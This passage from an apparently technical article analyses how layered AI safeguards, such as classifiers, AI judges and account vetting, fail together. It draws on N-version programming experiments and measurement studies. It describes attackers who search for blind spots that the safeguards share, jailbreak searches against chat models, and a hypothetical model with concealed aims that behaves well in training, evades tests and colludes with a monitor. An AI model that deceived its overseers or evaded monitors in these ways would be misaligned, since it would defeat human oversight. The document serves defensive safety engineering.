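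Even with a positive covariance, variety helps. Littlewood and Miller proved that if pairs built by one method are as reliable on average as pairs built by another, a mixed pair is better than either. So two classifiers trained in different ways should usually beat two trained in the same way, if they are about equally good. If one is much worse, its errors may outweigh the benefit of variety. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two individually inferior methods can also make the better pair because they differ more. This is why B and C beat A and B in the example.

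These theorems average over all the classifiers a team might have built. A finished classifier with fixed settings may always miss a given attempt or always catch it, so its a(x) is 0 or 1. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula still holds for a specific pair, with the covariance taken between the two classifiers' misses. A developer can get rates between 0 and 1 by sorting attempts into groups, but the groups are an approximation. Some novel disguises may be harder than others for both classifiers, in which case even 0.038 is too low.

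### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program was part of an anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and agreed not to discuss the project. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

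Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect only about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. Every shared fault affected students from both universities. When asked which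 parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave much the same answers.

Having several versions still helped. The average program failed on about 70 inputs in 100,000, while the average group of three using a majority vote failed on about 4. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They considered the project too small, the programmers' methods too casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had run their own experiment with six programming languages and found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

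Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence, and noted that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also found that the programs did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on that experiment.

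Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and they were right. Their critics were also right that student programs of a few hundred lines are weak evidence of how strong the dependence is in large systems. Knight and Leveson's point about unrelated faults applies to safeguards as well. Two classifiers may share no flaw and still miss the same attempts, so an engineer who inspects both and finds no shared bug has not shown that they fail independently.

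Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can justify assuming independence when failures must be as rare as they are in aircraft controls. AI safeguards fail far more often, so their developers can test for independence more easily. Of 1,000 representative attempts, about 11 would get past both A and B if the two failed independently, compared with about 38 in the two-group example.

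Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites two repetitions of the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, both of which found substantial common failures. A stack of safeguards is more like several inspections of one product than several versions of one program. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* covers inspections of this kind, and many of the results about difficulty also apply to them.

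### How AI safeguards come to share failures

The most general cause is probably that some attempts are harder to catch than others. To represent this, the network needs a node T for the type of attempt, with arrows to M_A and M_B. T could record whether the attempt is ordinary or novel, as above, what language the request is in, or whether the attacker has split the task into innocent-looking steps. Leaving T out also distorts what a developer can infer from a pass. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts Abraham Lincoln's remark that hearing a story through two channels doesn't make it more credible if both carry the same original report. Similarly, when two classifiers with the same weaknesses both pass a request, the second pass adds little evidence that the request is harmless.

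Safeguards are also more likely to miss the same attempts when they share training data or a base model. Ghanem applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write, defend and test software, and argues that systems with a common origin tend to overlook the same flaws. Buying a second system from another company removes only part of the overlap, since companies train on much the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. An attacker who plants malicious examples in public data may also affect every model trained on it. But Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether AI systems in all three roles fail together.

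The diagram needs a node for whether an attempt falls in a blind spot of the model that both classifiers share, with arrows from that node to both misses. A node called "base model" would not work, because it has only one possible value once the developer has chosen the model, so it cannot explain why some attempts get past both classifiers and others do not.

Attackers can also look for weaknesses that the safeguards share. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for an aircraft's sensors but not for people who can try another method when one is blocked. Attackers keep the methods that get past every safeguard, so over time more of their attempts are hard for every safeguard to catch. The missing arrow runs from the decision node D to T, because the mix of attempts depends on which safeguards the attackers face. If novel attempts rose from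 10% to 30% of the total in the example, the joint miss rate would rise from 0.038 to 0.109 for A and B, and from 0.02 to 0.04 for B and C. If every attempt were novel, the joint miss rate for A and B would be 0.36.

One safeguard can change what the next one receives. A filter that strips suspicious passages from a prompt may also remove the clue a human reviewer needed. Refusal training might teach a model to give dangerous answers in vaguer language, making them harder for an output classifier to recognise. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. The network is missing an arrow for this influence, from the first safeguard's miss to the second's. The influence can also be helpful, since a warning from a classifier may make the reviewer look harder. It exists only if the first safeguard is in place, so the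 network also needs an arrow from D to the second safeguard's miss.

Some harmful attempts can come from the model itself. A model with concealed aims might behave well in training and then act differently once deployed. Such a model could defeat both refusal training and pre-release tests, as well as a monitor built from the same model if the two cooperated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

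The missing node, H, records whether the model has concealed aims, and it has arrows to every safeguard that such aims could defeat. T can change with every attempt, but H stays the same throughout a deployment. A 1% chance of concealed aims therefore means a 1% chance that a large share of attempts get through, not that one attempt in a hundred does. A first month without incidents would be weak evidence against concealed aims, because a model that has them might be waiting for a better opportunity.

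The last common cause is an outage or a shortage of staff. Two classifiers may run on the same servers, and one small team may maintain the classifiers, vet accounts and review flagged cases. The missing node is the outage or shortage, with arrows to every safeguard that depends on the same servers or staff. Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware, in which an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Data on such systems are scarce, but they suggest that when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others between 7% and 40% of the time.

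When a system's safeguard classifiers go down, the outage causes misses if the system is designed to keep answering and false refusals if it is designed to stop.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

A developer can know these causes without knowing which safeguards share them. Dung and Mai tried to work this out for seven alignment techniques, most of them ways of training a model.

Three of the seven techniques fit easily into current training methods. Human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, AI feedback uses another model's ratings instead, and in weak-to-strong training a weaker supervisor teaches a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues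 no goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among AI systems, and a stronger system is then trained on the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
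|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn to deceive early in development | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
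| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same entry for every condition, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three inexpensive techniques together carries a high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalisation clearly affects both. They present the analysis as exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

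The table has several weaknesses as a guide to correlation. Dung and Mai chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, so much overlap was likely. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of failure conditions from two to four. The cost condition differs from the others because a technique that nobody pays for is not in use, so it cannot fail alongside other techniques.

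A more basic problem is that a shared "yes" says nothing about size. For two techniques that one condition affects, and that otherwise fail independently, the covariance is

q × (1 − q) × d₁ × d₂,

where q is the probability of the condition and d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which it raises each technique's chance of failing. This is the formula that gave 0.027 for A and B. If the condition had a probability of 1% and raised each chance of failure by only 0.1, the covariance would be about 0.0001. Both cases would appear in the table as the same pair of "yes" entries, so counting shared conditions could easily put pairs of techniques in the wrong order.

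Two techniques without a shared "yes" are not necessarily independent either. The list of conditions is incomplete, and different conditions may occur together. For example, models that learn to deceive might also be more likely to collude, so a technique vulnerable only to deception could fail at the same time as one vulnerable only to collusion.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls that work on an imperfectly aligned model, so the table has no column for classifiers like A and B or for account vetting like C. A developer could still use the method to list candidate common causes before building the network. Finding out how much each one matters requires running the safeguards on the same attempts and counting the joint misses.

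## What measurements show about AI safeguards failing together

Two studies from 2026 ran sets of AI safeguards against the same harmful requests or actions and counted how often they failed together. One tested defences around chat models, and the other tested checks on AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. In both, many pairs failed together more often than multiplying their miss rates would predict. In the second study, fixed rules paired with an AI model failed together at close to the predicted rate, but the evidence does not show that they fail independently.

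### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

Write 1 when a safeguard misses an attempt and 0 when it catches it. The miss correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two safeguards' ones and zeros over the same attempts. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both safeguards miss exactly the same attempts. For miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

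This follows from the definition of φ, so it holds for any two safeguards on any set of attempts. In the example with novel attempts, the joint miss rate of A and B exceeds the product of their miss rates by 0.027. Dividing that by the square root, 0.094, gives a φ of about 0.29.

A φ of 0.29 makes the joint miss rate three and a half times the product of the two safeguards' separate miss rates. The same φ has a larger proportional effect when the safeguards are better. If A and B each missed 1% of attempts, the joint miss rate would be 0.003, about thirty times the product. Adding B to A is still useful despite the positive φ, because it cuts the miss rate from 0.11 to 0.038.

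Unequal miss rates put a ceiling on φ. B misses 10% of attempts and C misses 20%, so B must catch at least half of what C misses, and their misses can never match exactly. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

φ can reach 0.95 for A and B but only 0.67 for B and C, so a φ of 0.5 would be much closer to complete overlap for B and C. The ceiling is very low when one safeguard is far better than the other. If one misses 3% of attempts and the other 74%, φ cannot exceed about 0.10, even if the weaker safeguard misses every attempt that the stronger one misses. In such cases, φ may be near zero only because one safeguard rarely fails.

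Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that is easier to read. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(p₁ × p₂). Two safeguards that fail independently are worth 2 layers. For A and B, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.038, so the pair is worth 1.45 layers. With complete overlap it would be worth 1.02. This floor equals 1 only when the miss rates are the same, and it rises as they move apart, so Yang reports it beside each value.

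The measure describes how much the safeguards' failures overlap, not how many attempts they stop. Two safeguards that fail independently and each miss half of all attempts count as 2 layers, even though a quarter of attempts get past both. A and B count as fewer than 2 layers, but less than 4% of attempts get past both.

### Same requests, same prompts and the assembled stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, their study of chat models, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed point out that the most obvious experiment does not measure a joint miss rate. A researcher attacks each safeguard separately, lists the harmful requests that succeed, and correlates the lists. But the researcher adapts the wording to each safeguard, so the safeguards see different prompts for the same request. Two safeguards could fail on all the same requests even if each would have caught the prompts that beat the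 other.

Nor does either comparison show what an attacker would achieve against the whole stack, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured all three quantities:

| Comparison | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests | Adapts a prompt to each safeguard separately | Whether the safeguards are weak against the same harmful goals |
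| Same prompts | Sends each prompt to every safeguard | The joint miss rate of safeguards working in parallel |
| Assembled stack | Attacks all the safeguards at once | What the developer would face after release |

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. The strongest safeguard was a guard model that classified both prompts and answers. Two probes read the chat model's internal activity, and two filters checked for unusual text. The other two safeguards were an instruction encouraging the model to refuse and a method that slightly alters the prompt several times and takes a vote among the answers. They ran automated attack searches for 100 harmful requests and repeated each search three times with different random seeds.

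With no safeguard, the main attack obtained harmful answers from Vicuna on 74% of requests. The guard model cut this to 3% and the voting method to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard in place, and the lists of successful requests from two such runs had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, and the uncertainty interval for a typical pair was 0.34 wide. The high φ values are therefore not strong evidence of shared blind spots, because the experiment could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from two runs of the same attack with no safeguards.

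Pairs that included the guard model had much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.11. The guard model's 3% failure rate caps those values at roughly 0.10 to 0.13, so the low values do not show that it fails independently of the others.

Much of the overlap arose because some requests are more likely than others to succeed even without safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ fell by 71% on Vicuna (from 0.585 to 0.171) and by 34% on Llama 2 (from 0.285 to 0.187).

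The overlap is still harmful, because a successful attack does the same damage whether two safeguards share a flaw or the request was simply easy for the attacker. But the control undermines the idea that these figures show which mechanisms overlap most, which a developer would need to know when choosing between them. The results fit a common cause behind many misses better than a special link between two particular safeguards.

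The Llama 2 results also show that a small sample can mislead. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 15 of the 100 requests, which left few to correlate. After two runs, the correlation with no safeguards was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. After a third run added two more comparisons, at 0.237 and 0.171, the results no longer appeared to confirm it.

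Alotaibi and Ahmed then sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard on Vicuna. Two safeguards had a φ of 1 with each other, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so each failed whenever the unprotected model would have failed. Two others blocked just 7 and 30 prompts. A developer can detect inactive safeguards by including the unprotected model in the comparison and checking which safeguards produce the same results as it does.

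A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed without it.

### What happened when the safeguards ran together

The most informative test of the combined safeguards left out the guard model, which blocked so much that little was left for the others to block. The remaining six together let 57% of requests through on Vicuna, while the best of them alone let through 65%. Multiplying the six individual rates gives a prediction of 14%, although this counts the model's own resistance six times.

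Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the result with a more careful prediction, the share of requests that had succeeded against all six safeguards in separate tests. This was 47%, so the combined stack performed ten percentage points worse than predicted. On Llama 2 the corresponding figures were 6.3% and 1.3%. They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards that separate tests cannot detect.

That explanation is plausible, but chance variation between attacks could account for much of the gap on Vicuna. Two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, and their correlation is 0.62, so by the identity above both succeed on about 67%. Requiring success in two separate tests lowers the prediction by seven points even without safeguards. The four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled showed gaps of about seven to nine points, and requiring success in six tests would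 lower the prediction further. The assembled result is still the right one for a developer to use, but the gap is weak evidence of interaction.

The evidence on false refusals is stronger because it does not depend on whether an attack happens to succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, Vicuna left between 8% and 39% of them unanswered. It refused 60% of the prompts in at least one of the seven separate tests, whereas it would have refused 81% if the refusals had been independent. The safeguards therefore blocked many of the same prompts, so a stack would refuse fewer harmless prompts than independence would suggest.

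When all seven ran together, however, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The result was the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and combining them with the rest produced new refusals. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the seven together refused 398.

These results affect how a developer should estimate the false refusals from combined safeguards. The example simply adds those from A and B. That sum is too high if both safeguards wrongly refuse some of the same requests, and too low if they interact in ways that cause more false refusals. Because A and B only pass or block text, the sum seems more likely to be too high.

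Changing the attack also changed how the safeguards compared. The guard model let 3% of requests through under the main attack but 19% under another that made about a thirtieth as many tries. Every other safeguard did better against the second attack, as expected with fewer tries. A miss rate or φ measured under one kind of attack may therefore not predict the value under another.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

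Yang studied a different kind of safeguard, a check that approves or blocks an agent's action before it takes effect. The test used 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, and 560 of the actions were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were general-purpose chat models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All the layers assessed the same actions, so the results give joint miss rates directly.

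In one comparison, the rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% that multiplication gives. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together if they failed independently, but they missed 5.2%. The pattern was similar across all the pairs:

| Combination | φ | Floor | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
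|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge (4 pairs) | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Two AI judges (6 pairs) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four AI judges | – | 1.13 | 1.65 |

Four judges were therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and together with the OpenAI judge it was equivalent to only 1.26 independent layers.

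If A and B had a φ in the range that Yang found for pairs of AI judges, their joint miss rate would be about 0.04 to 0.07. Their expected loss would be about 48 to 74, well above the 35 for B and C if those two fail independently.

Yang also tested whether a layer's own miss rate predicts how much it adds to a stack. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang took the actions that all three missed and counted how many another layer would catch. Over the four trios, the rules caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22, although the rules and the judges had broadly similar miss rates. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the trios had missed, so it added no protection to these stacks. Every judge had already caught nearly all the actions that the extra rules newly caught.

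Independence also helps little if a layer is poor at detecting the threat. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections, but Yang's project had used both collections to develop or improve the rules. In the third, which covered less familiar areas such as cloud identity and software supply chains, they missed 53%. Even if such a layer fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of what the partner misses.

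### The effect of counting rules

Each layer in Yang's study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A trained reviewer may stop the action in time, but the request may also sit unread in a queue. Yang had no data on reviewers and so calculated the results twice, counting requests for review once as catches and once as misses. The table above uses the stricter rule, which counts them as misses.

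The choice of whether to count review as a catch reversed five of Yang's conclusions, largely because the OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, while the other layers sent between 2 and 17. When review counted, this judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the most accurate of the four, but when it didn't, the judge missed 9.8% and did not stand out. Counting review as a catch also made it appear less correlated with the other judges. As a fourth judge it seemed to add 21 catches, but 8 of these were requests for review.

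A decision network would be clearer if the judge's node had a third state for review and the human reviewer were a separate safeguard. Otherwise the developer may count the reviewer's work as the judge's success, or count it twice if the combination also includes human review.

A similar problem arose in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which used another AI model to grade whether each answer was harmful. The grader gave no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly where the attack had worked. A second grader classified 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have understated the main attack's success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards.

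### Why the rules may still not be independent

Failing to detect a correlation is weaker evidence of independence than showing that any correlation must be small. Yang tried to show the second using the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. A pair of rules and judge passed only if its entire uncertainty interval lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed once Yang corrected for multiple testing. One pair's interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a useful negative correlation to a severe positive one.

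A looser test required only that φ be below 0.30. All four pairs passed it. But a pair of AI judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed, so Yang rejected the test.

The test material also calls for caution, because Yang's project produced both the rules and all three main collections. On 558 risky pieces of code from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules no longer looked nearly independent of the judges. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs combining the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main collections. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Combining different mechanisms still helped, but by much less.

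The difference between the two kinds of pair remained when Yang reran the judges with fixed model versions. Rules with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37. The individual error rates were much less stable. One judge raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an earlier collection with the same model version. In another collection, the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a model other than the one Yang requested. Developers who use an outside model as a safeguard should record which version answers each call, or they may estimate a miss rate for a mixture of two safeguards.

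### Shared errors across language models

The high correlations between AI judges agree with broader studies of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

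These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint miss rates, which depend mainly on how often both models are wrong. A safeguard deciding whether to stop a harmful attempt can also be wrong in only one way, by letting it through. Kim and colleagues' results therefore suggest that models reason alike, but a developer cannot convert those results into φ.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement between good models is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and it also accounts for which wrong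 answers the models favour. Among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They found that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. An output classifier that checks answers from a similar model may therefore accept the kinds of mistake it would make itself. They mention a related case among safety measures. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two act on the model in similar ways.

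Studies of computer code allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can see which programs fail the same test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. They found that 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed.

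Nogueira and colleagues then took the majority vote of groups of programs. Groups of three or five achieved less than half the improvement they would have if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the groups achieved only about a quarter. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that a developer who runs one model twice with different instructions should not count the two runs as independent safeguards.

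*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers repeatedly traced faults to a few weaknesses in the written specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not attribute their students' shared mistakes to their specification. The policy defining what classifiers and reviewers should block is similar to a specification. If it omits a type of harm, every safeguard built to follow it may miss that harm.

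Findings conflict on whether better models fail together more often. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that they do, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Weak models often made the same simple programming errors, which stronger ones avoided. The studies also used different tasks and measures, and choosing the same wrong option in a quiz is not equivalent to failing the same software test. It is too early to assume that upgrading a classifier will raise or lower its φ with the others.

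Results about voting also need careful interpretation, because most stacks of safeguards do not use voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. That last figure has little practical use in a legal quiz, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. But a stack that blocks an attempt whenever any safeguard flags it can benefit when only one safeguard is right, though it also acts on every false alarm. Studies of voting therefore tend to understate how much a stack can reduce misses, and they provide little information about how many false refusals it causes.

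### Agreement, conflict and gaps

In both safeguard studies, difficulty explained a substantial share of the overlap, but the share varied. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated it at 71% on one model and 34% on the other. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the study counted reviews and which other layers it used to identify the difficult actions. A developer has no good reason to apply any one of these figures to a new stack.

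Neither study identified a flaw shared by particular safeguards that would explain the rest. Yang tested one candidate, disguised commands, and found that two judges missed disguised actions together less often than they did other actions. Few joint misses involved such commands, so the result is evidence against a strong effect of that kind but is not conclusive.

Yang's formula allows a rough comparison of the studies. It gives about 1.7 layers out of a possible six for Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards without the guard model, close to the value for Yang's four AI judges. The comparison is rough because Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted the attack to each safeguard, whereas Yang tested every layer on the same fixed set of actions.

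Yang found a clear advantage in pairing two different mechanisms, rules and an AI judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell any pair of mechanisms apart, but this does not contradict Yang's result, because they had no working counterpart to Yang's rules. The only safeguard in their stack that used no AI model blocked almost nothing on Vicuna.

A more serious limit on Yang's finding is that it was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, leaving the judge as the only protection. Yang's evidence supports mixing mechanisms to reduce accidental overlap, but it does not show how well the mixture would withstand a determined attacker, and Yang warns against reading it that way.

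Both studies are also least informative about the strongest stacks. Yang's rules and four judges together missed 2 of the 560 dangerous actions, which gives an estimate of 2.8 layers with an uncertainty interval of 2.1 to 3.8. If a stack's true joint miss rate were one in a thousand, a test of that size would most likely contain no joint misses. Developers of highly capable models need to measure rates at least that low, and for live traffic they usually lack the labels that both studies relied on.

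The chat models in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study are small and more than three years old. Current models refuse harmful requests in different ways and are screened by newer classifiers, so a developer should not copy a φ from Vicuna into a network for a new release. Neither study tested account vetting or measured how well human reviewers perform, so neither can confirm the assumption that C is independent of the two classifiers. That assumption makes B and C the best pair in the example with novel attempts.

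## Putting dependence into the network

With no arrows between its miss nodes, the network gives A and B a joint miss rate of 0.011, although novel attempts raise it to 0.038. A developer can put that dependence into the network in several ways, which differ in what they assume and in how many numbers they need:

| Method | How it represents dependence | Numbers for n safeguards | For ten |
|---|---|---|---|
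| Common-cause node with two states | A fact about the attempt changes each miss rate | 2n + 1 | 21 |
| Direct arrows between all safeguards | Each miss rate depends on the earlier misses | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |
| Beta factor | A shared cause defeats the whole group | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple Greek letter or alpha factor | Shared causes defeat groups of different sizes | n | 10 |
| Correlations | One φ for each pair | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 |
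| Fréchet bounds | No assumption | n | 10 |

Most of these methods can reproduce the same joint miss rate for A and B, but they may give different estimates of the value of a third safeguard or the effect of improving A.

### A common-cause node

The usual repair is to add T, the type of attempt, with arrows to the misses it affects. The joint miss rate is then a weighted average over the types:

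joint miss rate = sum over types t of P(t) × a(t) × b(t),

where a(t) and b(t) are the two miss rates on attempts of type t. This is the calculation that gave 0.038. For three safeguards a two-state node needs seven numbers, as many as a complete table of their joint misses, so it saves work only in larger stacks.

The node also assumes that A and B miss independently within each type of attempt, so T must account for all of their dependence. Measured difficulty often accounts for only part of it. When Yang ran the safeguards on another team's code and counted requests for review as catches, difficulty accounted for 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses between the rules and an AI judge, but only 58% to 69% of those between two judges. A node for difficulty would therefore leave out more of the dependence between two classifiers like A and B than between rules and a classifier.

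Difficulty can also vary continuously. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

log-odds that request i gets past safeguard d = α_d + u_i,

where α_d describes the safeguard and u_i is the difficulty of stopping the request, which follows a bell curve. This needs only n + 1 numbers, one for each safeguard and one for the spread of difficulty. On Vicuna the spread was 2.73, so a request one standard deviation harder to stop had about 15 times the odds of getting through. For the fifteen pairs without the guard model, difficulty alone would produce an average φ of 0.487, compared with 0.585 observed.

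For pairs that included the guard model, the prediction was too high by an average of 0.089. The formula assumes that difficulty shifts the log-odds equally for every safeguard, but the guard model blocked nearly everything. In the example, the formula would give account vetting (C) a higher miss rate on novel attempts, although C misses 20% of both types, and would therefore underrate B and C as a pair. The two-state node avoids this error by giving each safeguard its own miss rate for each type.

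### A direct arrow between safeguards

An arrow from M_A to M_B requires no theory about the cause. B misses 34.5% of the attempts that A misses and 7.0% of those that A catches, so

joint miss rate = 0.11 × 0.345 = 0.038.

For two safeguards this takes three numbers, and a developer can get all of them by running both on the same attempts.

The arrow and the common-cause node fit these data equally well, but they give different results when the developer changes a safeguard. If the developer retrains A to miss 5% of attempts instead of 11% and updates only A's table, B's miss rate falls from 10% to about 8% in the network with the arrow, even though nobody has changed B. In the network with T, it stays at 10%.

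An arrow from one safeguard to the next is right when the first changes what the second receives, as when a filter removes a passage that a later check needed. The table for that arrow then holds only when the safeguards run in that order. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the same seven safeguards in a different sequence are a different system. A and B each judge the attempt without affecting the other, so a common cause describes their dependence better than an arrow between them.

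### The beta factor and its refinements

Nuclear engineers have few records of several components failing together, so they often use models with very few numbers. The beta-factor model splits a component's failure probability, Q, into a part that affects it alone and a part from causes that disable the whole group:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The probability that two components both fail is then about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)². With Q set to 0.105, the average miss rate of A and B, a β of 0.31 reproduces their joint miss rate of 0.038.

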